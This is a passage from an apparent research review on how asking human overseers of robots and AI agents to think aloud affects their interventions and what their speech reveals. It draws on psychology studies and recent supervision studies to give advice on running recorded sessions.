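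In the interviews, drivers did talk about choosing. One said, "I think you have to decide whether braking or swerving will work," which sounds more like a general view of emergencies than a memory of one. Another said of the more distant pedestrians, "I knew I wasn't going fast enough to ever hit them." Banks took this as a sign that the driver had assessed the risk, though this was not obvious in the speech from the drive. The driver could also have worked it out afterwards, knowing that nobody had been hit. However, Banks's examples of speech from the drives include a similar remark about not being in danger at that speed, so at least one driver seems to have thought this at the time.

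The simulator also recorded speed and braking, and all three drivers hit at least one pedestrian:

- The first driver braked hard in all five emergencies but still hit the last pedestrian. The peak in braking looked like the other four. In the interview, the driver said they had seen the hazard but reacted too slowly.
- The second driver hit the last pedestrian without braking at all. Banks concluded from the driver's commentary that they had probably been checking their speed.
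- The third driver hit the first three pedestrians and braked more weakly than the others, at an average of 4.7 meters per second squared compared with 6.2 and 6.3. Banks blamed poor control of the brake pedal and recommended more practice in the simulator.

The speech was useful here because the braking record alone would not have suggested that the second driver was looking at the speedometer. But Banks goes too far in treating these explanations as established. The first driver already knew about the collision when explaining it, and the time between the pedestrian's first step and the start of braking would better test whether that driver reacted slowly. An eye tracker could have tested the explanation for the second driver, who may also have checked the speed partly to have something to say.

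Three people are too few to estimate how often cues go unspoken, and Banks presented the study as a pilot. The follow-up, with 48 drivers, analyzed retrospective reports, so it can't show what people leave out when they speak during the task. An overseer has less to do with their hands than a driver and may have more attention left for talking. But a sudden stop probably resembles these emergencies more than the rest of the session does.

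### Operators with time to talk

If drivers omitted their decisions only because they were in a hurry, people doing a slower job should explain themselves better. In *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, Bainbridge (1974) studied students and experienced operators as they shared out electricity among five simulated steel furnaces, trying to use as much as possible without exceeding a limit for each half-hour. They adjusted the power only nine or ten times an hour. Comparing so few actions with the displays revealed little about how people made decisions, so Bainbridge asked them to think aloud. Logs of overseers who rarely intervene also reveal little about how they decide.

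The operators seldom gave reasons for quantitative decisions. They would say that the power needed changing, or by how much, without saying how they knew. They had time to chat with the experimenter, so being rushed can't be the whole explanation. Bainbridge notes that Cooke and Beishon found the same in other slow processes, and suggests that decisions people make frequently become habitual and drop out of conscious reports. This fits Ericsson and Simon's later account of practice.

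The operators also said very little about their overall strategy. Bainbridge had to infer it from the order in which they mentioned things, by sorting their phrases into about a dozen routines and then looking for the smallest set of conditions that explained each switch between them. The result is a theory about the operators, and it rests on Bainbridge's openly stated assumption that speech reflects the underlying thinking without distorting it.

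The speech did reveal where people's attention was. When power use changed sharply while an operator was reviewing the furnaces, the operator would finish the review before mentioning the change, and their words then suggested they had only just noticed it. The silence was informative because Bainbridge knew when the change had happened and could compare that with what the operator said next.

Speech could also explain actions that looked like mistakes. An operator might plan to cut the power when a certain furnace reached its next stage. If another furnace changed stage first, the cut might no longer be necessary, but an operator who hadn't updated the plan could make it anyway, and nothing on the display at that moment would explain why. An overseer might similarly decide, "If it drifts left again, I'm stopping it," and act on that several minutes later. Someone who listened only to the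 last few seconds before the stop would miss the reason.

### When describing a cue does harm

Research on verbal overshadowing gives designers a reason to be cautious about asking what exactly looked wrong when a supervisor says "don't like that" before a stop. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. Those who described the robber were 25 percent worse at picking him out of a lineup.

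Schooler (2014) called the finding sometimes difficult to replicate and sometimes disputed. A large replication that year largely settled whether it was real. Zwaan (2014), in *Verbal overshadowing*, recounts that 31 laboratories took part, and that there was a second round because an error in the instructions had put two of the tasks in the wrong order. In the *Registered Replication Report* (2014), people who described the robber straight after the video were 4 percent less likely to identify him than people who hadn't described him. Those who waited 20 minutes before describing him were 16 percent less likely. The second figure is the fairer comparison with the original, and it suggests that the effect is real but smaller than first reported, and that it depends heavily on timing.

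Ericsson (2002), in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity*, attributed the harm to the instructions, which told people "to describe each facial feature in as much detail as possible" and to keep going for five minutes. This is a good argument for giving overseers the neutral instruction, which lets them say "hm, no" and leave it there.

It is less reassuring about follow-up questions, because "What exactly looked wrong with the arm?" is a request for this kind of description. Earlier studies of concept learning suggest the same problem, and their tasks are closer to an overseer's job than remembering one face is. In 1947, Hendrix found that people who had to state a principle after learning it became worse at applying it to new cases. Sowder found no such harm in 1974. Ericsson and Simon report Sowder's explanation that Hendrix had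 demanded a complete and precise statement.

No one seems to have tested whether describing a robot's odd movement makes an overseer worse at spotting it again. It plausibly might, because an overseer who calls the movement a "wobble" may start watching for wobbles and overlook the late braking that first bothered them. It is therefore best to ask detailed questions about such movements after the overseer has finished supervising that agent.

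### How much silence tells a designer

Suppose the overseer stops the robot forty times and mentions a horn before twelve of the stops. Horns may not have caused all twelve, and they may have caused some of the other 28, because an overseer can mention a horn that had nothing to do with the stop or react to one without mentioning it.

The strength of an overseer's silence about a cue as evidence depends on two probabilities. Let $c$ be the probability that the overseer mentions the cue when it contributed to a stop, and $f$ the probability that they mention it when it did not. A mention multiplies the odds that the cue contributed by $c/f$, and silence multiplies them by $(1-c)/(1-f)$. The table uses invented values for two of the cues discussed above.

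| Cue | $c$ | $f$ | Effect of a mention on the odds | Effect of silence on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horn | 0.9 | 0.2 | Multiplied by 4.5 | Multiplied by 0.13 |
| Pattern recognized through practice | 0.1 | 0.02 | Multiplied by 5 | Multiplied by 0.92 |

A mention is about equally informative for both cues. Silence is strong but not conclusive evidence that the overseer didn't respond to the horn, and almost no evidence about whether they responded to the practiced pattern. Nobody has measured these probabilities for overseers, and they probably change with workload, since Ericsson and Simon found that people say less when a task becomes demanding.

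A designer should test whether a stated cue actually prompts the intervention, for example by checking whether the overseer still intervenes when the cue is absent. The designer should also not rule out a cue just because the overseer didn't mention it.

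## How speaking changes when and whether people intervene

An overseer who talks throughout a session may intervene differently from one who works in silence, even if everything they say is true. Suppose a warehouse robot is rolling toward a crossing as a forklift approaches. An overseer who is mid-sentence may see the forklift but press stop half a second later than usual.

The overseer may also miss the forklift altogether. The log then contains no stop, and the agent is trained as if driving into the crossing were acceptable. Speaking can also change the overseer's threshold for acting. They may notice the forklift as early as ever but, having just said "that's probably fine," wait for a clearer sign of danger than they would have needed in silence. The threshold can also fall, so that they stop the robot for things they would normally let pass.

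Each of these changes can reduce the number of timely stops, so it helps to count unnecessary stops as well to tell the changes apart. Suppose an overseer stops the robot at 34 of 40 real hazards and 10 of 200 harmless events while silent, but at only 28 of the hazards while talking. If unnecessary stops also fall, from 10 to 4, the overseer has probably become more reluctant to stop the robot. If they stay at 10, the overseer has become worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

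### A bottleneck in choosing responses

People can watch, listen and move at the same time, but they seem unable to choose two responses at once. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviewed experiments in which people responded to two signals in quick succession, for example by pressing a button to show the pitch of a tone and then naming the highest digit on a screen. The closer together the signals were, the longer people took to respond to the second one. At short intervals, presenting the second signal 100 milliseconds earlier often slowed the response to it by almost 100 milliseconds, so the response came hardly any earlier.

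Psychologists call this slowing the *psychological refractory period*. It occurs even when one signal is a sound and the other a picture, or when people respond to one with their voice and to the other with their hand, so competition for the same ear or hand can't explain it.

Pashler argues that people recognize a signal, choose a response and then carry it out, and that only choosing the response is a bottleneck. He compares it to a bank with one teller. A customer who fills in a deposit slip slowly while waiting in line loses no time, but one who is slow at the window delays everyone behind. Dimming the second signal, which makes it harder to recognize, had less effect when the two tasks overlapped closely, because people had to wait to choose the second response anyway. Making the second response harder to choose added the same delay however far apart the signals were.

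Carrying out a response mostly doesn't delay a second task. In one experiment, people took 489 milliseconds longer to press three keys than one, but this delayed their spoken response to a second signal by only 64 milliseconds. Similarly, saying "the" over and over barely affects people's reasoning. Silently subtracting sevens is much more disruptive to tasks that require choosing a response, according to informal studies by Whipple and Pashler.

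An overseer's delay should therefore depend less on moving their mouth than on working out what to say. Let $u$ be the share of the time that working out words occupies the bottleneck, and $b$ the length of each occupied stretch. If the overseer recognizes hazards at moments unrelated to their speech, the decision to stop has to wait with probability $u$, and the wait averages half a stretch:

$$\text{average delay} = \frac{u\,b}{2}$$

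If free talk occupies the bottleneck half the time, in stretches of 0.3 seconds, the average delay is 75 milliseconds. An overseer who spends 80 percent of the time working out explanations, in stretches of one second, would be 400 milliseconds late on average and sometimes a second late. These invented values illustrate why a few long explanations could delay interventions more than many short remarks.

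On this account, the overseer should still see the forklift on time, because recognition can continue while they choose words. In one of Pashler's experiments, people could find a green T among green Os and red Ts almost as accurately while choosing a response to a tone. But finer judgments, such as comparing two boxes of nearly equal width, seem to require the bottleneck, so an overseer who is talking may be slower to judge whether a robot's gripper is slightly out of line.

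The delay may also be avoidable. In experiments by Logan and Burkell, a tone sometimes signaled that people should abandon their response to a letter and make a different one. When they abandoned the first response in time, the new one was no slower than usual. Pashler concluded that people can interrupt the bottleneck stage. An overseer who drops a sentence as soon as the forklift appears may therefore lose very little time, which supports the instruction to act first and let the talking stop. But Logan and Burkell's participants knew they might have to switch, while an overseer absorbed in an explanation may not be ready to.

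Practice doesn't seem to remove the bottleneck. In *Central interference in driving*, people in a driving simulator had to brake when the brake lights of the car ahead came on, and to report, by voice or by hand, how many times a light or sound had occurred. The closer together the two tasks began, the later people braked, even though braking is a highly practiced response. An experienced overseer could be late to stop an agent for the same reason.

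### Competition for shared resources

Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, gives a different explanation, in which people have several limited pools of mental resources and can divide each pool between tasks. Two tasks interfere more when they are difficult and when they draw on the same pools. Wickens distinguishes the pools in four ways:

- perceiving and thinking draw on different resources from choosing and carrying out actions
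- spatial tasks draw on different resources from verbal ones
- seeing draws on different resources from hearing
- within vision, recognizing objects draws on different resources from sensing movement and orientation

A simple version of the model scores each task 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, then adds up to 4 points for overlap on the four distinctions. The total ranges from 0 to 8. Watching a robot is mostly visual and spatial, whereas speaking is verbal, so they overlap little. An overseer who talks freely during an easy stretch might score 3, with one point for each task and one because both require choosing actions. Explaining decisions during a difficult stretch might raise this to 5. If the overseer also has to listen for a grinding wheel, the score might reach 6, because they hear their own voice at the same time. These scores are illustrative, since nobody has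 fitted the model to overseers.

Wickens cautions that the model predicts which situations will cause more interference, but not whether performance will be acceptable or which task will suffer. Which task suffers depends partly on which one the person protects. Horrey and Wickens tested a version of the model on drivers who did other tasks in a simulator. Across nine conditions, it accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how much the extra task interfered with responses to unexpected hazards, although nine conditions are not a very demanding test. The model predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected it at the expense of other things.

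An overseer who prioritizes watching will say less when the robot does something difficult. One who prioritizes talking, perhaps because an experimenter keeps prompting, will have less attention left for the robot. Fluent talk during a busy period may therefore mean that the overseer was not watching the robot closely.

The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for easy sessions. If choosing responses is a bottleneck, short delays should occur whenever the overseer has to choose a word and decide to stop the agent at the same time, even when the overseer is relaxed. If resources are the problem, speaking should have little effect until the combined demand exceeds the person's capacity. After that, people may miss hazards as well as respond late, and talking should interfere more with cues they have to hear than with other cues.

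Hertzum and Holmegaard provide a weak test of the last prediction. People who thought aloud while breaking codes were slower to deal with interruptions, but the delay did not depend reliably on whether the signal was a sound, a white square or both. That looks more like a bottleneck than competition for hearing. However, the study had only 32 participants, and the sound was an obvious one-second signal. A motor slowly rising in pitch might be much easier to miss while talking. Wickens also treats the bottleneck as a special case of limited resources, in which the pool for choosing responses is very small, so evidence for one account does not rule out the other.

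### Watching for hazards while talking

The experiments closest to supervision use a hazard perception test, in which people watch films from a driver's viewpoint and press a key when they see a hazard. They don't steer, so like a supervisor they mainly watch and occasionally respond. The speaking task is usually based on commentary driving, in which police and other advanced drivers continuously say what they can see, what might happen and what they intend to do.

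Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014), in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, found that people giving a commentary responded to hazards more slowly than a silent group. In a second experiment, they tried to make talking easier with a shorter, clipped commentary. Both the clipped and full commentaries made people slower and less accurate than silence. The two versions did not differ detectably, possibly because deciding what belongs in a commentary takes more effort than saying it.

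Eye tracking showed that the speakers first looked at hazards no later than the silent group did, but responded later. The bottleneck account predicts this, since people should see the hazard on time and then have to wait before choosing to press. The lower accuracy is harder to explain this way, unless some presses came too late to count. People can also look straight at a hazard without recognizing it.

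The experiments confounded speaking with training, because only the speakers had watched a film with an expert's commentary. Young, Crundall and Chapman (2017), in *Commentary driver training*, separated the two. They showed a 30-minute driving film to 48 licensed drivers, mostly around 20 years old. Half the drivers heard an expert's commentary and half watched without sound. All of them then watched three blocks of clips, each lasting about seven minutes and containing ten hazards. Half of each group gave a commentary during the first two blocks, and everyone was silent in the third.

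Speakers who had heard the expert took about 400 milliseconds longer to respond and identified fewer hazards. They did no better in the second block than in the first, so a little practice did not help. The difference disappeared in the third block, which suggests that it came from talking rather than from a lasting habit. Speakers who had not heard the expert showed no such impairment.

The 400-millisecond figure combines delays with misses, because when someone missed a hazard, the researchers entered the longest response time that would have counted as correct. If that limit were four seconds later than a typical response, missing an extra 10 percent of hazards would raise the average by 400 milliseconds, even if nobody pressed the key any later.

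The accuracy score also combines two kinds of error. A response counted as wrong if the person didn't press during the hazard or pressed far too often, typically 5 to 20 times in a clip with one hazard. The researchers excluded two people for pressing too often on most clips, and the group sizes show that both were speakers who had heard the expert. Two people are not much evidence, but hearing an expert point out one potential hazard after another could plausibly lower someone's threshold for pressing.

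It isn't clear why hearing an expert made talking interfere more. Young and colleagues suggest that only the trained speakers predicted what other road users would do. However, they had told the untrained speakers to say what might happen and to talk continuously. These speakers may have ignored part of the instruction, but the researchers did not analyze the recordings, so we can't tell. Another possibility is that the trained speakers were trying to remember and match the expert's style. Pashler notes that people who hold something in memory are somewhat slower on a task that requires quick responses, probably because they are less well prepared for it.

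Untrained commentary may not be as safe as it appears, too. With 12 people in each untrained group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between speaking and silence, about 1.2 standard deviations. Speaking also led people to make shorter, more frequent fixations as they watched the road, whether or not they had heard the expert. The researchers attribute this to the extra verbal workload. An overseer who looks at each thing more briefly might still notice a forklift but miss a slowly drifting gripper.

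A 1997 experiment by Crundall and Underwood, which Young and colleagues describe, is more favorable to the neutral instruction. Following Ericsson and Simon's method, people said what they were looking at and thinking during a hazard perception test. Speaking affected neither their responses nor their eye movements.

All these tests presented hazards much more often than most overseers would meet them. Someone who waits 40 minutes between stops may become bored, and talking might help them stay alert, but a seven-minute block with ten hazards can't show whether it does. Pressing the key also didn't change what happened next in the film, whereas an unnecessary stop wastes an overseer's time and affects the agent's training.

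### Controlling a system while talking

Overseers who take the controls also have to decide what the agent should do instead. Dickson, McLennan and Omodei studied such decisions in 2000, in the forest-fire experiment mentioned earlier. They trained 60 people and randomly assigned them to work in silence, to voice the bases of their decisions, or to voice other thoughts. People who voiced the bases of their decisions performed significantly worse than the silent group.

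The people who voiced other thoughts scored between the silent group and the group who explained themselves and, as Hertzum and Holmegaard point out, did not differ reliably from either. The experiment is therefore evidence that explaining was worse than silence, but not that it was worse than talking freely. Hertzum and Holmegaard also note that the study did not confirm that participants were under time pressure. An overall performance score can't show whether the people who explained themselves acted late, overlooked fires or simply made worse choices.

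Because of this result, Gonzalez avoided speech during the task in *Verbal Protocols in Real-Time Dynamic Decision-Making*. Four people operated a simulated water plant in real time, switching pumps on and off to meet deadlines, and then commented on a replay at the original speed. This prevented talking from interfering with the work, but Gonzalez observed that people evaluated their earlier decisions instead of just recalling what they had thought.

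McGeorge and Burton (1989), in *The effects of concurrent verbalization on performance in a dynamic systems task*, found the opposite of the forest-fire result. In two experiments, people learned to control a changing system, a task that earlier research had found people tend to learn without being able to explain what they learned. Those who voiced their reasoning controlled the system significantly better. McGeorge and Burton thought speaking helped people take in the available information. A graph of the system's behavior also helped, and they suggested that when people have both aids, the benefit of one can hide the benefit of the other, which might explain why earlier studies had found no effect of speaking.

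People in this task seem to have taken turns with the system at their own pace, so thinking for longer did no harm. Some supervision also lets people take their time. If a robot proposes an action and waits for approval, an overseer who explains each decision might learn the robot's habits faster and make better judgments.

Driving on real roads is faster-paced, but drivers can adjust their speed. In *Is it really good to talk?*, Salmon, Goode and colleagues (2017) had people drive an instrumented car around a set route four times, twice while giving a verbal protocol and twice without. Between junctions, the researchers found no differences in speed, braking or steering. At roundabouts, people braked harder on the way in and accelerated harder on the way out when they were not speaking.

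Salmon and colleagues interpret this as a possible benefit of speaking. Drivers may have prepared for the roundabout earlier because they had mentioned it, driven more gently because someone was recording them, or slowed down to give themselves time to talk. These measurements are of ordinary driving, so we can't infer from them how speaking affects an emergency stop. An overseer who can't slow the robot down also can't make time to talk in the same way.

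Earl, Mavin and Soo (2017) were more pessimistic in *Demands on cognitive processing*, a case study of pilots in a flight simulator. They used reports from during and after the task, and concluded that telling operators to think aloud may interfere with their thinking under some conditions and make complex work less safe. The case study gives a reason for concern but no good estimate of how often the problem occurs. Pilots also have to talk as part of their job, and thinking aloud may interfere with this. Overseers who coordinate with a colleague by radio could have the same problem.

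Hertzum and Holmegaard tested time pressure by giving people only 25 seconds per guess for half of the codes. People solved fewer codes and reported a higher workload under the limit, but it did not make thinking aloud any more harmful. With the limit, the silent group solved 38 percent of the codes and the think-aloud group 44 percent. Without it, they solved 62 and 72 percent. Fox and colleagues' meta-analysis likewise found no difference between studies with and without time limits.

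But 25 seconds is a long time when watching a robot approach a crossing. The interruptions were closer to real supervision, because people had only five seconds to acknowledge each one. People who thought aloud responded to 91 percent of them, compared with 96 percent for the silent group. The difference was not statistically reliable, but missing another 5 percent of dangerous actions would matter a great deal in supervision.

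One of Hertzum and Holmegaard's results fits neither account of interference. When the interruptions were purely visual, people who thought aloud solved 63 percent of the codes, compared with 39 percent for the silent group. With sounds, the groups did about equally well. The researchers considered whether sounds overload hearing while visual signals don't interfere with speech, but this can't explain why talking would make people better at solving codes. With 16 people in each group and many comparisons, chance is a reasonable explanation.

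### Whether explaining under time pressure does the harm

One way to reconcile these results is that speaking does harm when people have to explain themselves or follow a prescribed format during a task that keeps running while they speak. The table shows how far the studies support this.

| Study | Task | Time pressure | Speech demanded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickson, McLennan and Omodei | Simulated forest fire | Intended but not confirmed | Bases of decisions | Worse performance than silence |
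| Dickson, McLennan and Omodei | Simulated forest fire | Intended but not confirmed | Other thoughts | No reliable difference from silence |
| Young and colleagues (2014) | Pressing a key at filmed hazards | A few seconds per hazard | Full or clipped commentary, after an expert's example | Slower and less accurate |
| Young and colleagues (2017) | Pressing a key at filmed hazards | A few seconds per hazard | Commentary modeled on an expert's | About 400 ms slower and less accurate, even after practice |
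| Young and colleagues (2017) | Pressing a key at filmed hazards | A few seconds per hazard | Commentary without an example | No cost detected, but shorter fixations |
| Crundall and Underwood | Hazard perception test | A few seconds per hazard | Thinking aloud | No effect on responses or eye movements |
| Hertzum and Holmegaard | Code-breaking with interruptions | 25 seconds per guess on half the codes; 5 seconds to acknowledge an interruption | Thinking aloud | No added harm from the time limit, but slower responses to interruptions |
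| McGeorge and Burton | Controlling a dynamic system | Apparently none | Reasoning | Better control |
| Salmon and colleagues | Driving on a real road | Partly under the driver's control | Verbal protocol | Gentler braking and acceleration at roundabouts only |
| Earl and colleagues | Flying in a simulator | Flight tasks in real time | Voicing thoughts | Possible interference under some conditions |

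The forest-fire experiment and the modeled commentaries fit this explanation well. So does McGeorge and Burton's finding that people improved when they explained their reasoning with no apparent deadline. Crundall and Underwood's result also fits, because their participants had to respond quickly but could say whatever they were thinking.

The researchers detected no harm from untrained commentary, which doesn't fit this pattern, since the instructions told people what to talk about and to keep talking, and the hazards lasted only seconds. Either the experiment was too small to detect the harm, the speakers mostly ignored the instructions, or prescribed speech is harmful only when people are also trying to imitate someone.

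Neutral speech is evidently not harmless in every task. People responded more slowly to interruptions in Hertzum and Holmegaard's study, which used a neutral instruction and asked for no explanations. Earl and colleagues' warning about voicing thoughts likewise applies to neutral speech. Russo and colleagues' students even became less accurate at mental addition while thinking aloud, although they could take as long as they liked.

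None of these studies varied both the kind of speech and the time pressure within one task. Dickson and colleagues compared kinds of speech in a single simulation, and Hertzum and Holmegaard varied the time limit but used only one kind of speech. The idea that explaining is harmful specifically under time pressure comes mainly from comparing a simulated fire with McGeorge and Burton's control task. The two tasks differ in many other ways, any of which might explain the opposite results.

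The evidence suggests that explaining or imitating a commentary can make people noticeably worse at tasks that need quick responses, while speaking freely usually does less damage but can still delay them. This is another reason to give overseers the neutral instruction, and a reason not to play them a recording of an expert's running commentary beforehand, even though that might seem a natural way to teach them what to do.

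### Changes in the threshold for acting

These experiments provide much more evidence about speed and accuracy than about thresholds. The two people who pressed the key too often and the gentler braking at roundabouts may hint that speaking changed how much danger people would tolerate, but neither shows it. The two accounts of interference don't predict whether people would tolerate more danger or less, because they concern what people can do at once, not how cautious they want to be.

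Knowing that colleagues will hear the recording could plausibly make an overseer intervene earlier or later. One overseer may stop the robot early, because a needless stop is less embarrassing than a collision they had just described as unlikely. Another may wait until the danger is obvious enough to justify the stop. Averaging over both people could hide the effect, as with Russo and colleagues' four tasks.

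The distinction also determines how much a team can repair afterwards. A late stop is at least recorded in the log, so an engineer can look in the preceding seconds for what the overseer objected to. But if the bottleneck account is right, subtracting the same delay from every stop would not correct the timing. In the earlier example of free talk, half of the stops would have no delay, and the rest would be late by up to 0.3 seconds.

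When an overseer misses a hazard or raises their threshold for stopping the robot, the log has no stop to correct, whereas a lowered threshold adds stops that look just like the others. If an overseer who is talking stops the robot whenever a forklift is within ten meters, but would normally let it come as close as five, the robot may learn to keep the larger distance and continue to do so after the recording sessions end and nobody is talking.

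## Setting up and running a session

Before writing any instructions, a team has to decide when the overseer will speak. The overseer can talk throughout the session, keep to short phrases, speak before each intervention, speak just after it, or speak while the agent is paused. The choice depends mainly on how long the agent can safely wait.

### When the overseer speaks

Having the overseer talk throughout the session gives the fullest record. It includes cues that the overseer noticed but did not act on, such as a horn from another aisle. Without those, nobody can tell whether horns lead to stops or are just common. However, talking slightly delays any stop that comes up in mid-sentence. Talking throughout suits most jobs that leave the overseer's voice free, but not those in which the overseer has to use a radio or listen for a faint noise.

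Short phrases such as "horn" or "drifting left" take less time to say, and people who are thinking aloud properly tend to use them anyway. A team should allow them but not require them, because an overseer who has to compress every thought into two words is editing. In Young and colleagues' hazard tests, a clipped commentary was also not detectably faster than a full one. A fixed vocabulary, such as "sound," "path" and "speed," would be easy to analyze but would require Level 3 speech. Short phrases leave more to interpret than full sentences. "Drifting" could refer to the robot or to its load, and an analyst may need video to tell which.

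When overseers speak before acting, every intervention has a remark attached and the order of the two is clear. But the intervention is delayed until the remark ends. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, "forklift coming, I'm stopping it" takes two seconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second covers three meters. This delay rules out speaking first for urgent stops. Announcing the intervention may also change the decision. The overseer may reconsider while talking, or the forklift may turn away, and the log will then contain no stop. Speaking first works when nothing happens until the person acts, as with the household chores in the EgoTL dataset or a coding agent that waits for approval before running a command.

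If the overseer acts and then speaks immediately, the remark doesn't delay the action. On Ericsson and Simon's account, the cue may still be in short-term memory a second later, but by then the overseer has also seen what happened next. If a forklift comes round the corner just after the stop, an overseer who says "forklift" may mean what they heard before pressing the button or what they saw afterwards. If overseers speak only after stops, the record also omits the cues they ignored, and having to comment on every stop might discourage borderline stops. This option suits a machine that stands still once stopped better than it suits Luo and colleagues' robot arms, where the operator takes the controls and may steer for several seconds before having the attention to speak.

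Pausing the agent at each intervention lets the overseer speak for as long as they like without delaying the stop. A simulator can freeze the whole scene, so no new events influence the report. On a warehouse floor, only the robot stops, so the overseer may still see new events, such as an approaching forklift, that influence the report.

Standing still can also be dangerous. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) had people judge what an autonomous vessel should do in 40 harbor scenes with hazards such as a fire or a diver's flag. Holding position was an acceptable choice in only 45 percent of them. They picked these scenes because they were unusual, so stopping is probably acceptable more often on an ordinary day, but an overseer is most likely to intervene when something unusual happens.

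Coding agents can usually wait for a developer, and many developers want them to. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65 percent of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. A team could record what developers say at these check-ins without adding much time.

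However, pausing the agent while the microphone is on can make overseers feel they are being asked a question, and people tend to answer questions with explanations. If the agent pauses only after stops, the overseer will soon work out what the team wants to hear about. Adding a few pauses at random moments would make this less obvious and show what the overseer notices when they don't intervene.

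For most physical robots, it is best to have the overseer speak continuously, in whatever fragments come to mind, with the rule that acting comes before speaking. A team with a simulator can also run other sessions with pauses, but should analyze them separately because the pauses give the overseer longer to think.

### Four recent sessions

Recent studies have made these choices in quite different ways, although none of them had people supervise an agent that trained on their interventions.

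In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026), Dutch driving assessors supervised a simulated automated car in real traffic jams. A hidden professional drove the car. The assessors, who normally train driving examiners, sat in the back behind a wall with a screen showing the road ahead. They pressed two buttons on a dummy steering wheel to take control, either when a tablet turned orange or red, or when they chose to.

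Christensen and colleagues had five people take over a small autonomous vessel by remote control near a buoy with a diver's flag. Three of them had never driven a boat. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise AI coding agents on their own projects over a video call. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people playing ARC-AGI-3 games, colored-grid puzzles whose rules and goals players have to discover.

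| | Driving assessors | Vessel operators | Developers | Game players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Took control when alerted or when they chose | Took control after an alert, as instructed | Monitored, redirected or stopped a coding agent | Made every move themselves |
| Instruction about speaking | Voice thoughts and decisions, especially before, during and after taking control | Talk aloud while assessing the scene and taking over | Think aloud, with brief instructions "as needed" | Say everything, continuously and in detail |
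| Practice | 11.5 minutes on average, on the way to the traffic | A spoken example and a test drive | Brief instructions only | A controls tutorial and a practice game of up to 10 minutes |
| Reminders to speak | From the experimenter, as needed | Neutral prompts when necessary | After an extended silence | On screen after about 10 seconds of silence |
| Length | 73 minutes on average | One takeover and a short drive to a dock | About 40 minutes | Up to 60 minutes per game, three games by default |
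| What the researchers kept | 8 of 10 people; audio faults ruined the other two recordings | All 5 people | 19 of 20 people | 144 completed games |

The driving study is most like the warehouse, because the assessors could take control at any moment and had real traffic to watch. In nearly ten hours, they took control 43 times on their own initiative, while the experimenters raised 84 separate alerts. The 43 unprompted takeovers are the useful cases. When someone takes over because a screen has turned red, the alert is most of the reason, and the overseer of a learning agent seldom gets one.

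Even these depended partly on who was running the session. One of the four experimenters raised non-urgent alerts relatively often. Two others more often let a situation escalate, for example by letting a large gap open to the car in front, and their participants took over unprompted many times. The assessors also had more attention left for talking than most operators would, because the hidden driver kept steering after a takeover.

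The vessel study provides little evidence about why people intervene, because the operators knew from their briefing that they would need to take control, and they sat to one side until the vessel had started to avoid the hazard. Their comments are evidence of how they made sense of the display, which is what the researchers wanted to improve.

The developers supervised software that changes course when corrected, but they often weren't watching it. Park and colleagues distinguish monitoring from waiting, when a developer leaves the agent running and turns to something else. "I do something else—other work, or I just watch YouTube," one developer said. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 57 percent of developers reported that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. If a developer is silent because they are reading email, reminding them to talk will get them talking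 about email. A recording of this kind of supervision needs to show when the developer was looking at the agent. Because every developer brought a different project, nobody can compare how two of them handled the same event.

Liu and colleagues describe their procedure in the most detail, but their task is the least like supervision. Their players chose about 950 moves per completed game, so they talked mostly about what to do next, whereas an overseer mostly judges what the agent is about to do.

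Keeping only completed games also skews the results. Liu and colleagues report that players recovered from 916 of 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or subgoal, but everyone in the sample went on to win, which nearly guarantees a high recovery rate. A supervision team that discarded sessions ending in a collision would similarly lose the records of many hazards its overseers had missed.

The instructions are also wrong for an overseer. They told players, "We care primarily about how detailed your think-aloud explanation is," and promised to pay for any extra time. Putting detail ahead of speed doesn't lower the score in a game that waits for the player's next move, but an overseer who did so would finish their sentence before pressing stop. The word "explanation" also invites Level 3 speech.

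### From the instructions to the end of the session

The experimenter should read the same neutral instruction from a sheet every time, without singling out the moments the team cares about. An overseer who hears "especially when you stop the robot" learns that the team cares about stops, and may stop the robot more often or prepare something to say about each stop.

Any example of thinking aloud needs the same care. Christensen and colleagues gave operators one that included "I think I will take over by using the joystick now because," followed by the reason. This example teaches people to announce and justify an action before they take it.

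Good examples seem to help people understand the think-aloud task. In *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training*, a randomized trial with 20 golfers, people found the training clearer when it included examples from golf. They did not differ significantly from golfers with traditional training in how much they spoke or in the type of things they said, though a trial this small could have missed quite a large difference. For an overseer, examples from the same job might also suggest which cues to mention. An example from an unrelated task is safer, such as a driver saying "bit more, bit more, wall, okay" while parking a car.

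Practice should begin with a task that has nothing to do with robots. Ericsson and Simon recommend this because people, and students especially, are so used to explaining themselves that an instruction alone may not stop them. Their example is multiplying 24 by 36. For an overseer, it makes sense to add a visual task, such as counting the windows in one's home from memory. If the overseer says "I'm doing the tens first because it's easier," the experimenter can point out that there is no need to explain, rather than having to interrupt the session later to do so.

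Practice also shows who can't talk and work at the same time. Taber (2016), in *Educational Research Methods*, repeats a suggestion that about a tenth of potential participants in most studies can't. This is a textbook's rule of thumb, but it is reason enough to check. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who could not finish the practice game in ten minutes. A team that screens its overseers should report how many it turned away, because its results will apply only to people who can do both. The others could supervise in silence and comment on a replay, although they may then reconstruct their reasons instead of remembering them.

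Participants next practice using the stop control, first in silence and then while talking. One driving assessor noticed mid-drive that the buttons didn't seem to respond while the screen was changing, and concluded, "Next time I will hold a second." Waiting like that would delay a takeover for reasons unrelated to traffic or speech. Christensen and colleagues had operators move the vessel forward, move it left, turn it through 180 degrees and then try whatever they liked. This was sensible because the joystick started at half strength and gained full control gradually, so a first-time user could easily have thought it wasn't working.

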